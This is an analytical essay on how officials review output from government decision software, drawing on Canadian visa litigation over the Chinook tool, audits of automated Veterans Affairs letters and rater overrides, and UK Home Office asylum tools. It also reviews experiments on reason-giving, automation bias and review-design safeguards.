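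The officer refused the visa, doubting that she would go home afterwards. One ground was that she was bringing her son, which weakened her ties to Iran. The other was that the course wasn't a logical next step for someone who was self-employed and had a business to maintain.

Justice Michael Battista found both grounds unreasonable. Mehrara's husband was staying in Iran, and the officer hadn't explained why the son's journey mattered more. The officer also hadn't explained the conclusion that the course made no sense, even though the study plan gave detailed reasons for taking it.

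An officer who read "self-employed" and "workshop management" in a spreadsheet and skipped the study plan would be likely to make the second mistake, but a hurried officer with a paper file could have made it too. The judge didn't need to decide which had happened, because the reasons didn't address the evidence in either case.

Mehrara's lawyers wanted the court to go further. Courts normally presume that an official has considered all the evidence, but the lawyers argued that this presumption shouldn't apply to files processed with Chinook. They also said that the official record was incomplete without the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet and any *risk indicators*, which are warnings based on trends the department has detected.

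The judge kept the presumption, but said it shouldn't be hard to overcome when the reasons fail to mention important evidence. He held that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to assessing the reasons, and that reviews would become unworkable if judges had to read every passing note. Mehrara's file had no risk indicators, and the officer testified that she didn't know what they were. Apart from the working notes, the spreadsheet only rearranged information that the department held elsewhere.

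This approach helps applicants because they can win without proving anything about the software. But even a successful case does not establish whether the software contributed to the mistake. The court sent Mehrara's application to a different officer, who could use the same columns and the same ready-made reasons.

Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that applicants who blame the tool have to show how it affected their case but often can't get the information they need. With Chinook, the department may have deleted that information on the day of the decision. Justice Battista warned that this daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing material could matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators.

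Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that judicial review is a poor way to find out how governments use technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and changes to legislation instead. That seems right for Chinook. A request can reveal the manual and the list of template reasons, but it can't recover deleted notes.

### Template reasons after *Mehrara*

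Later judgments accept template wording in principle. In *Mirrajaby v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court judge saw nothing wrong with it as long as the reasons, read with the file, explain the result. The officer's reasons in that case didn't explain it. Ziba Mirrajaby, who wanted to visit her husband for two weeks, had sent detailed financial information, but the officer wrote only that her finances were insufficient.

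She won, but a right to contest a decision is worth less when the court rules after the event. The ruling came a year after the planned visit. The judge saw no point in sending the application back and left her to make a new one.

In the Federal Court case *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the officer gave even less explanation. The notes gave no reason for the finding that Imran Ilyas's business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated." Ilyas suspected that no human had been involved, partly because three entries in the case system were all timestamped 4:47:48 pm. The judge found no evidence that Chinook had decided alone, and the system listed an officer's identification number. But he set the refusal aside because he couldn't follow the reasoning.

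The government's lawyer suggested that the officer might have wanted documents such as an itinerary. The judge agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister’s counsel can’t replace* reports the same principle in *Bista* (2026). This rule prevents the department from issuing an unexplained refusal and working out the grounds only if somebody sues.

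Two judgments from 23 March 2026 show how much depends on the file. Both applicants were Iranians who wanted to visit relatives. Officers refused both on the same three grounds: the applicant had significant family ties in Canada, the applicant had none elsewhere, and the purpose of the visit was inconsistent with a temporary stay.

| | Peyman Farajollahi | Mohammadmahdi Shaterhosseini |
|---|---|---|
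| Family in Canada | Sister and sibling-in-law | Common-law spouse and their children |
| Family in Iran | Parents and another sister | Parents and four siblings |
| Other ties to Iran | Work as a surgeon; returned after three earlier visits to Canada | Said that he had a job there |
| Result | Refusal set aside | Refusal upheld |

In *Farajollahi v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), a Federal Court judge couldn't see why a sister in Toronto counted as a significant tie when parents and a sister in Tehran didn't. The officer had also ignored the applicant's work as a surgeon and his record of returning home. In *Shaterhosseini v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), also in the Federal Court, the judge thought an officer could reasonably expect a man to be less willing to leave his spouse and children.

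The different results partly make sense, because when a man's spouse and children live in Canada, a reader can supply the reasoning that the template leaves out. But the two judges seem to have asked for different amounts of explanation about the family in Iran. One faulted the officer for not explaining why parents and a sister there didn't count. The other accepted the same statement about a man with two parents and four siblings there, because he hadn't pointed to further evidence of those ties.

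Neither judgment mentions Chinook. Both officers may have used it, and they may have spent the same time on each file.

In *Kamyab* (2026), the Federal Court dismissed a claim of "mass refusal" of work permits along with a complaint about inadequate reasons, according to *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026). Even if an agency refuses many people in the same words, each applicant still has to show what was wrong in their own case.

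### Why are there so many more immigration cases?

The Canadian Press reported in May 2026 that applicants brought about 6,400 immigration cases to the Federal Court in 2020, 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025. They brought another 6,600 in the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the 2025 quarterly average. Several immigration lawyers partly blame automation for the increase. They say officers spend less time on each file and that refusals which once contained a short explanation now consist of "canned lines".

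The department replies that it has processed record numbers of applications and has fewer places than applicants. More refusals would lead to more lawsuits even if officers worked as before. One of the lawyers who criticised the technology agreed that this could explain part of the rise.

The evidence doesn't show how much automation contributed. The department developed Chinook in 2018, and the number of lawsuits in 2020 was still normal for the decade, so the timing doesn't point to a simple causal link. But officers may have come to rely on the tool gradually, and the pandemic also affected applications. The total number of lawsuits can't separate these effects. It would help to know the number per 1,000 refusals, and whether that rate rose more in the visa categories or offices that adopted Chinook first.

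The lawyers' accounts are better evidence about the quality of particular decisions. Andrew Koltun described an Afghan client who won in court because an officer hadn't looked at all the evidence. After that win, a second refusal copied the reasons from the first and repeated the mistake, so the client had to go back to court.

### Automated notices to veterans' survivors

Most Canadian template cases involve an officer who wrote too little. At VA, software grants some death benefits and writes the letters without human involvement. In its April 2026 review, VA OIG checked these letters against § 5104 and VA's own manual.

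The inspectors sampled 160 grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. None of the decisions listed the evidence properly. Most named only the death certificate, even though the software may have used other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. In 145 cases, the letter also lacked the required findings in the claimant's favour. The letters had a section for these findings, but it typically referred survivors to a general attachment about the law.

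Omitting favourable findings from a letter that grants the benefit can harm the claimant, because those findings bind VA in later decisions unless there was a clear error. A widow whose letter records that she is an eligible spouse can rely on that finding if VA reviews her case again. Without it, she may have to prove her eligibility again. She is also unlikely to complain about the omission, because she got the benefit.

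An analyst reported in April 2020 that VA's automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The responsible office closed the report the same month, reasoning that the decision would list the certificate and the letter would list the application. The inspectors reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar faults.

At the time, VA's manual also required a long explanation of each decision, and nearly all the automated decisions lacked one. After the inspectors shared their findings in March 2025, VA removed this requirement for all survivors' claims, including those that staff decide. The inspectors accept that a short explanation is often enough, but staff are supposed to add more when a case needs it, and the software can't recognise those cases.

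Faults in the letters were far more common than improper payments. The figure of at least 2% for improper payments is a deliberately cautious minimum. The inspectors' central estimate was 418 of about 8,100 decisions, or 5%, but it is based on only nine cases and has a range of 124 to 713.

VA maintains that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements. It argues that the law doesn't set a minimum number of favourable findings or specify which document must contain them. The second point is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving the findings out of both documents. VA nevertheless agreed to improve the letters, with a target date of 31 October 2026.

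VA can fix most of these defects by changing the software, since a program that can process a marriage certificate can also list it in the letter. The improved letters could satisfy § 5104 even if no one at VA had read the claims. Congress addressed human involvement in a separate law, the 2022 PACT Act, which required VA to explain in a modernisation plan how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The inspectors found that VA didn't tell Congress in the plan that some grants involved no human.

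### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers on the Home Office's asylum tools. The opinion is advice to a campaigning client, not a judgment, but it sets out the arguments a court would probably hear.

The legal risk arises when a caseworker relies on a summary that omits something. The caseworker may then have failed to take relevant evidence into account or based the decision on a mistake of fact, and either can make the decision unlawful. The barristers don't claim that the tools are unlawful in themselves. They see no failure to weigh the evidence if a caseworker uses a summary but also considers the whole transcript properly. They also don't think, on what they know, that caseworkers have handed their decisions over to the software.

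A second argument concerns the Home Office rather than the individual caseworker. British public bodies have a duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before acting, called the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 case. The barristers argue that this duty is especially demanding in asylum cases. They think the Home Office risks breaching it unless it measures how often the tools are wrong and checks whether they are biased or make decisions worse. It would also have to consider other ways of saving time, such as an index that points to passages in the transcript without rewriting them.

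The most ambitious claim is that fairness gives asylum seekers a right to know that AI is being used and to see what it produced. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers think this claim is strongest for the interview summaries, because applicants are well placed to correct summaries of their own interviews. The Home Office has said that it won't tell applicants when AI is used, because the summary is an extra aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript.

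The Home Office's position has some support in existing practice. English courts have long accepted that ministers can make decisions based on their officials' summaries, as long as the summaries include the important facts, and the people affected don't normally get to read those summaries first. But a minister's official has read the file, whereas perhaps nobody reads an asylum transcript closely if the caseworker doesn't.

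Disclosing the summary before the decision would also let the applicant point out missing facts. An applicant can challenge the grounds given in a refusal, but the refusal may not mention a fact that the summary omitted. Disclosure would help less if the applicant had no lawyer or interpreter, and reviewers would spend some of the time the tool saves on checking replies.

The government's guidance, the AI Playbook, calls for openness and meaningful human control. The barristers think the Home Office probably has no direct legal duty to follow the whole Playbook, but they expect courts to use it when deciding what is reasonable and fair. According to Open Rights Group, after the opinion appeared, the Home Office confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question that it hadn't followed the Playbook's principles for the pilots.

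### What the reasons leave out

Two Canadian visa officers could refuse the same applications with the same template sentences, even if one read every document and the other read only the spreadsheet. A judge who follows *Mehrara* compares the sentences with the evidence. Since both are the same for the two officers, the judge would uphold the same refusals for each. The share of refusals upheld in court therefore doesn't show which officer relied on the tool.

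The officer who reads the files would probably refuse different people and sometimes add a sentence about the evidence. Courts can catch some overreliance from the reasons officers give, since an officer who never saw the study plan can hardly explain why it was unconvincing. They catch it only when the applicant sues and the missing evidence is important enough to need an answer. An officer who accepts a wrong summary and explains the decision clearly may give reasons that look better than those of a careful colleague who writes badly.

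Software that drafts tailored reasons could make this harder. The refusals in *Ilyas* and *Mirrajaby* failed because they didn't engage with the evidence. A language model could mention Ilyas's school in Pakistan and Mirrajaby's bank statements, and give a plausible ground for finding each insufficient. The court would then have less to object to, even if the officer had read no more than before.

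Several of the legal rules depend on what the official did: whether someone drew strongly on a score (*SCHUFA*), whether human involvement was meaningful (the British Act), and whether the officer considered the evidence (the Canadian presumption). A decision letter is weak evidence on all three. Records of which documents the official opened, what the tool displayed and whether the official changed anything would be better evidence, but an agency may not keep them, and in *Mehrara* the court didn't require the department to produce them.

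## Does having to give reasons make officials judge more independently?

A decision letter is weak evidence of how closely an official read the file, but having to write one could still change how officials read. Whether it does seems to depend on when they write and what they have to explain. In experiments, serving Chinese judges were less biased when they wrote their reasons before deciding. In a large American experiment, writing reasons did not reduce party bias. The most relevant studies of software advice tested a general sense of accountability, not a duty to explain each decision.

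Some agencies ask for an explanation only when an official disagrees with the software, which can discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. American inspectors found thousands of unwarranted overrides in one such system, but they also found that most overrides were right.

### Writing before and after the decision

Suppose Dana Price's reviewer has to write down why each payment counts as income before choosing a result. To give a sensible reason for the £300, the reviewer has to find out what it was, and the bank statement labels it "loan". Now suppose the reviewer has to give grounds only after clicking "reduce payment". The reviewer can copy "Bank statements show £300 of undeclared income" straight from the software's summary, and it will read as if they had checked the statements themselves.

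Writing reasons before deciding leads the reviewer to the evidence, whereas writing them afterwards only justifies a decision already made. The legal duties mostly concern the reasons that the affected person receives, so an official can comply with them in either order. Even an official who writes the reasons first may already have decided, because people can settle on an answer within seconds of opening a file.

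### Judges who had to write first

Zhuang Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested serving Chinese judges using a stimulus designed to give them negative feelings towards a defendant. The stimulus affected judges who went straight to their decision significantly more than judges who had to write down their reasons first.

In a second study, a compulsory period of deliberation without writing had a similar effect. The benefit may therefore come from the extra time rather than the writing. If so, an agency gains little by making reviewers write reasons quickly, and production targets could cancel the benefit of requiring reasons. But a pause may work less well in an office, because a caseworker with a backlog will probably open the next file instead of thinking about the case, as a judge with nothing else to do probably would.

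The bias in these studies was a feeling about a person, which judges could correct by reconsidering what they had already read. A reviewer with a faulty summary is instead missing a fact. If the summary leaves out the word "loan", the reviewer will find it only if having to write reasons prompts them to go back to the statement. Having to write reasons should therefore reduce prejudice more than it reduces errors caused by omissions, although nobody has compared the two.

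Judges can also write respectable reasons for a biased decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that factors outside the law could sway serving Chinese judges, then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. A well-argued judgment is therefore poor evidence that its author was impartial.

Judges who know they shouldn't have considered something have a motive to hide it. But a reviewer who has copied a tool's mistake may sincerely believe the reasons in the letter and have nothing to hide. The tool's summary supplies the grounds, so the reviewer doesn't need clever legal technique to justify the decision.

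Having to give reasons might also make people stick more closely to formal rules when the rules and fairness conflict. Katz and Zamir (2025) tested this previously neglected possibility in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*. For a reviewer, such an effect could be good or bad. If a tool states a general rule and the law contains an exception, a reviewer who looks up the law in order to write reasons may find the exception. But if the exception depends on the reviewer's discretion, following the tool's general rule is easier to defend in writing.

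### Reasons that did nothing to party bias

*Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* compares written reasons with a more demanding exercise. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, ran three experiments with American adults, each built around a well-known bias:

- **Party loyalty.** People judged a highway bill that the researchers attributed either to their own party or to the opposing one.
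- **Wording.** People chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Describing deaths makes people gamble more, although the options are the same.
- **Scale.** People judged a crop-insurance scheme that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. Support should be higher for the larger number, but people tend to ignore it.

Some participants explained their view in a few sentences before choosing. Others did a rough cost-benefit analysis first. For the highway bill, they estimated what a trip 30 minutes shorter was worth to them, multiplied it by ten billion trips and subtracted the $15 billion cost. They didn't have to follow the result. The figures below are percentage points:

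| | Participants | Difference without the exercise | Change with written reasons | Change with cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra support for own party's bill | 4,679 | 29.7 | 0.0 | −10.9 |
| Extra gambling when the text describes deaths | 1,975 | 28.3 | −4.4 | −9.5 |
| Extra support for five times the jobs | 1,171 | 0.2 | +10.1 | +5.3 |

In the last row, an increase is an improvement. The increase there is the best result for written reasons, but it falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The 4.4-point reduction in the second row could easily be due to chance. The zero for party loyalty is more informative, because the sample was large enough that a true reduction of more than about six points is unlikely.

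These people wrote their reasons before they chose, as Liu's judges did, so writing reasons first isn't enough by itself. Chen and Libgober suggest that people who wanted to support their own party could give a vague but plausible reason, whereas the calculation drew their attention to the numbers. Many participants got the calculation wrong, yet their party bias seemed to shrink as much as it did for people whose figures made sense. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the numbers changed what people paid attention to.

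The exercises sometimes worked better together. Neither made much difference alone, but the effect of wording fell from 26.8 points to 12.9 among people who did both.

Another study they cite had more success in reducing party bias. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) urged people to judge an energy law even-handedly and told them they would have to justify their judgement. This substantially weakened the influence of party cues. People received both instructions together, so the effect may have come from the request to be even-handed rather than from having to justify their judgement.

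Party loyalty resembles selective adherence, since in both cases people accept what fits a view they already hold. A caseworker who distrusts foreigners can nearly always find an acceptable reason to write under "explain your decision". An instruction such as "copy out the reference line of every payment you counted as income" is harder to answer from prejudice, or from a summary that leaves the line out. The cost-benefit result suggests that specific requests like this would work better, but the participants were ordinary citizens judging policies, not officials judging claims. None of the experiments so far, including those with judges, tested reliance on AI.

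### Does accountability make people check a machine?

*Automation Bias*, an older study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could miss a problem that the automation hadn't reported, or follow the automation when it was wrong. Making pilots accountable for their actions had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

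In other flight simulations, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that automation bias can fall when people are responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Monitoring a cockpit is very different from reading a benefit claim, so this finding may not apply to benefit reviewers.

In an experiment closer to office work, *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They told some participants that the system could make errors, told others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest general information. Participants warned about errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but those told they were responsible did not. Participants who checked more also tended to pick more suitable applicants.

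Telling people that a decision is theirs is different from asking them to defend it afterwards. Agencies often do only the first, by saying in their guidance that a human remains responsible. Kupfer and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this makes anyone check the system's output. The effect of a warning about errors may not last either. VA's blood pressure sheets carried a warning, and some raters apparently relied on them anyway. Designs that force people to think have a better record. *To Trust or to Think* (Gajos, 2021), a study with 199 participants, found that such designs reduced overreliance, although people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

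Lerner and Tetlock (1999), whose review Chen and Libgober summarise, offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. People who know they will have to answer for a decision pay more attention to how they make it, but the extra attention reduces bias only if it brings to mind a new way of solving the problem. A pilot can look at another instrument, while a reviewer who can see only the summary has nothing else to consult.

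Accountability can also make bias worse if one choice is easier to justify than another. In an office with an official tool, agreeing with the tool is usually easier to justify. A supervisor will probably accept "the system recommended it" more readily than "something about the bank statement looked odd".

### Explaining only disagreement

Some systems build this difference into the form. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it after a year of information requests. They include training material that mentions deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens.

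According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Privacy International argues that these rules push officials towards accepting recommendations, especially when they have targets and backlogs. That is plausible, but the documents describe only the rules, not how officials respond to them. To measure the effect, the Home Office would need to know how often officials accept wrong recommendations.

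The Home Office has refused to say which decisions IPIC makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants would "game" the system by submitting false information. The campaigners reply that knowing the kinds of recommendation wouldn't show anyone how the tool makes them. Even if the Home Office is right, its argument doesn't justify the one-sided rule, because officials could record their reasons for accepting a recommendation without showing them to migrants.

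To illustrate the effect of such a rule, suppose an official receives 60 recommendations a day, six of them wrong. A glance at a case takes one minute, a proper check takes six minutes, and an explanation adds another five.

| | Explanation for rejections only | Explanation for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept after a glance | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Check and accept | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
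| Check and reject | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Under the one-sided rule, which requires an explanation only when an official rejects a recommendation, an official who has checked a case can save five minutes by accepting the recommendation. Requiring an explanation for every decision removes that incentive, but officials can still finish faster by glancing at a case instead of checking it.

The one-sided rule takes much less time, though. An official who checks all 60 cases and rejects the six wrong recommendations spends half an hour a day on explanations. Explaining every decision would take five hours, on top of six hours of checking. No agency is likely to pay for that, and officials would soon be pasting in stock sentences like those in the Canadian visa refusals.

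The same numbers show how sure an official has to be before rejecting a recommendation is worth the trouble. Let *q* be the official's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and *v* the number of minutes that the official would give up to get the decision right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, rejecting is worthwhile when

*qv* − 5 > (1 − *q*)*v*, or *q* > ½ + 5/(2*v*)

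If officials don't have to explain a rejection, they should reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If they do, an official who would give up 20 minutes to get the decision right has to be more than 62.5% sure that the tool is wrong before rejecting its recommendation, and one who would give up 10 minutes has to be more than 75% sure. An official who would give up only 5 minutes will never reject anything. The rule therefore has little effect on the most conscientious officials and a large effect on those who were already a weak check on the tool.

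Real officials don't make this calculation, but they do seem to respond to effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people rely less on wrong AI output when checking it becomes easier relative to the task. By inference, they would rely on it more if disagreeing took more work.

There is also a good case for one-sided rules. The Swedish employment caseworkers did worse on average when they departed from their algorithm, and an extra five minutes may stop an official from overriding on a weak hunch. Allegheny County went further and required a supervisor to approve overrides. Explanations of overrides can reveal faults in the tool. If ten officials report that it counts loans as income, the agency knows what to fix, whereas it would learn little from 54 notes a day saying that a recommendation looked right.

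### Nearly 10,000 questionable overrides at Veterans Affairs

VA's rating software warns raters and has calculators that suggest a result. Raters can override the warnings and the suggested results, but they must give a justification. They choose it from a list, type it in, or do both, depending on the kind of override.

Inspectors examined a sample of overrides from April to September 2024 for VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026). They estimated that raters had made about 50,800 overrides in those six months and that about 9,900 were either unwarranted or badly justified:

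| What the rater overrode | Estimated overrides | Unwarranted | Warranted but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Warning about an unnecessary re-examination | 660 | 480 | about 20 |
| Two calculators and a warning about an extra benefit | 24,100 | none in a sample of 46 | – |

In one case, a rater gave a veteran 30% for flat feet and 10% for plantar fasciitis, another foot condition, using the same foot pain to support both. VA overpaid about $3,700. Another rater ignored a re-examination warning and kept a temporary 100% rating when it should have dropped to 10%. That error cost about $16,000 in benefits and $490 for an unnecessary examination.

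Only about 5,200 of the 9,900 decisions were wrong, so the larger figure is weaker support for making overrides harder than it seems. Raters were right to override in about 80% of the cases involving the two problem warnings and in about 90% of all cases. An override helps on average if it is right more than half the time, so VA would have made many more mistakes if raters had always followed the software's warnings. But nearly three in four overrides of re-examination warnings were wrong, so VA has good reason to make those overrides harder, though not the others.

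The estimates are also rough. Most of the 9,900 comes from a sample of 61 overrides of the warning about double-counted symptoms, so the true figure could be about 3,000 higher or lower.

The VA Office of Inspector General also found no unwarranted overrides of the calculators. All 24 overrides in its sample for the calculator that suggests a disability rating were warranted. VA's own staff later judged only about 64% of overrides of that calculator accurate. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the two groups must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. The inspectors judged whether the override itself was warranted, which is the more relevant question for the veteran.

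Raters made thousands of wrong overrides even though they had to give a reason for each one. There might have been more without the requirement, but VA had given raters little reason to take it seriously. It had no published guidance on what a justification should contain, and nobody regularly reviewed the overrides. Quality teams got that job in 2018, but VA removed the review procedures in 2019, after staff found that most overrides were correct and that sorting through them was difficult. One regional office had more than 15,000 overrides still waiting for review.

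Raters did much better on warnings about double-counted symptoms, where they type their own text, than on re-examination warnings, where they choose from a drop-down list. The difference probably has more to do with the warnings than with the list, since raters also choose from a list for the warning about the extra benefit, and all ten of those overrides in the sample were warranted.

The inspectors looked only at overrides, so they couldn't count the raters who followed a wrong warning. A rule that requires reasons only for disagreement leaves an agency with the same gap, because it has nothing to examine when a rater accepts a mistake.

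Another VA calculator shows why that matters. It worked out special monthly compensation, an extra payment for severe disabilities, and filled in the codes automatically, while an older version made staff enter them by hand. In November 2023, inspectors received an allegation that the automatic version was wrong for several combinations of disabilities, according to VA Office of Inspector General (2025). Dayton Daily News' *VA’s disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* reported that most of the mistakes would be underpayments, ranging from $132 to $4,170. VA withdrew the automatic version in October 2024 and kept the older one, but didn't know how long the fault had existed.

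VA has agreed to define what counts as a valid justification, bring back regular reviews and give raters individual feedback on their overrides. It also plans to finish a new dashboard for tracking overrides by 31 December 2026. Feedback should help more than another field to fill in, because some staff had assumed their overrides were accurate when nobody told them otherwise.

### When software writes the reasons

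In Liu's third study, leaving the writing of reasons to somebody else, as many judges do with law clerks, reinforced judges' biases. A likely explanation is that people sometimes discover they can't defend a result when they write the reasons themselves, and delegating the writing removes that check.

If this is right, software that drafts the reasons could have the same effect on reviewers. A reviewer who has to write Dana's letter may notice that they don't know what the £300 was for. The software's draft labels the money "undeclared earnings", which hides that gap. This inference extends a claim about judges and their human assistants to officials and software. A clerk might also tell the judge that the decision makes no sense, whereas a language model will usually produce a fluent justification for whatever result it receives.

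The closest test comes from Shenzhen in southern China, where a court uses a language model to help write judgments. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning for it, and the judge revises the text. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, predicted that this process would amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so an agency shouldn't assume that machine-drafted reasons do as much harm as Liu's delegation study suggests.

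Liu and Li expect judges to keep deciding first, because judges remain accountable for the result. But the software used in Shenzhen's courts also analyses the facts and key issues during trials, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). A judge who sees that analysis before deciding may not have an independent view when reading the draft. Dana's reviewer is in an even weaker position, because the software recommends the result before it drafts the letter. If the recommendation is wrong, the letter would reinforce the tool's mistake, whereas the draft in Liu and Li's account reinforces what the judge already believes.

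Zheng (2026) reported that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. If they worked the same hours, they spent about a third less time on each case. They presumably saved some of that time by typing less. But if Liu's forced pause worked because it gave judges time to think, they may also have lost some useful thinking time.

Drafting software could also help if the draft shows the evidence. A letter that listed each disputed payment with its reference line would show the reviewer the word "loan", which they might otherwise miss because they did not open the statement.

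But if the software drafts a letter only for the result it recommends, the one-sided rule returns in practice, even where the law requires reasons for every decision. The reviewer can agree by signing the letter, but disagreeing takes five minutes of writing a new one. An agency could remove that difference by having the software draft a letter for whichever result the reviewer chooses, though the reviewer would then lose the discipline of writing out reasons, whether agreeing or disagreeing.

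## Which safeguards improve review, and how can an agency test them?

Most rules on government software rely on an official's power to reject the output, a simpler safeguard than written reasons. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies of this kind for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that people mostly can't. An agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who signs off on each case, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

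That is a good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight can't work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether it does. With a checklist, an auditor asks, for example, whether the agency has made staff aware that they may trust the system too much. In an empirical test, staff oversee the system for a while, and auditors record whether they detect and override its errors. The checklist takes few resources, but an agency could pass even if its reviewers catch no errors. The empirical test requires people who can run experiments, and its results may not apply to another office.

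*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls oversight effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe, including harm caused by the overseers. By that standard, a reviewer who overrides the system at random makes things worse.

Green could accept most of this. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool, not to abolish oversight. It is harder to decide what to do about tools that agencies already use without having tested the people who check them.

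### Deciding before seeing the output

If a reviewer works out Dana Price's income as £640 before seeing the tool's figure of £940, the mismatch gives them a reason to check the bank statement again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in a 2021 experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

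| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. All three left people much worse at spotting the ingredient than people who had no AI to mislead them.

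Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the extra thinking must have cost something when the AI was right. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, which puts accuracy on the other meals at about 72% with immediate suggestions, from (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08)/0.75, and about 67% with the other designs. If *e* is the AI's error rate and these figures stay the same, the designs improve overall accuracy only when

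0.19*e* > 0.05(1 − *e*)

This means an AI that is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The five-point loss could be due to chance, so the 21% figure is very rough. But a safeguard that suits a poor tool may lower accuracy with a good one, and that loss is worth accepting only if the tool's errors do much more harm than the reviewers' own.

Deciding before seeing the advice can also make people ignore good advice, as the child-protection teams in Douglas County may have done when they looked at the score only at the end. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's assessment.

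The form for the first judgement should allow "I can't tell yet", because people tend to stop giving that answer once they see advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. If Dana's reviewer doesn't know what the £300 was, that is a good reason to ask her.

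The agency should also hide the reviewer's first judgement from the tool. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, compared an AI that gave its opinion first with one that saw the clinician's opinion first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it gave its opinion first and 48% of the time when it saw the clinician's first. A reviewer could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

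The main drawback is that reading the whole file to make a first judgement would take up most of the time the agency hoped to save. A quicker version would ask reviewers only about the facts that the tool often gets wrong, such as the source of each large payment, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Showing the source

An extraction tool can show the source passage for each statement, so the reviewer sees the word "loan" beside the £300. This helps the reviewer catch false statements but not omissions.

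People read sources if they are close at hand. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 online workers eight claims to assess, each with an AI verdict and two documents that they could open on the same screen. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies where the sources were links to other websites, people clicked them 10–28% of the time. However, the workers had up to five minutes to read the two documents for each claim, which is an easier task than reviewing a benefits file.

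Participants still accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of its correct ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

Other evidence on showing sources is mixed. An experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) linked citations to less overreliance. But in *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with AI-written answers to questions about academic papers, using a display that matched each claim to its evidence. With this display, they trusted the answers less than with ordinary citations, yet edited them about as much. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated screen discouraged them from checking.

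*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a citation also leaves the reader to judge whether the source supports the statement. The tool could link "undeclared earnings" to the right line of Dana's bank statement and still be wrong. Displaying the line itself is safer than linking to it, because a reviewer who takes the link as proof would be worse off than one who had no link and felt uneasy.

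### Explaining the output

By 2021, several experiments had found that explaining a system's recommendations didn't reduce people's overreliance on them and could increase it. Researchers had hoped that seeing the reasoning would help people notice bad recommendations.

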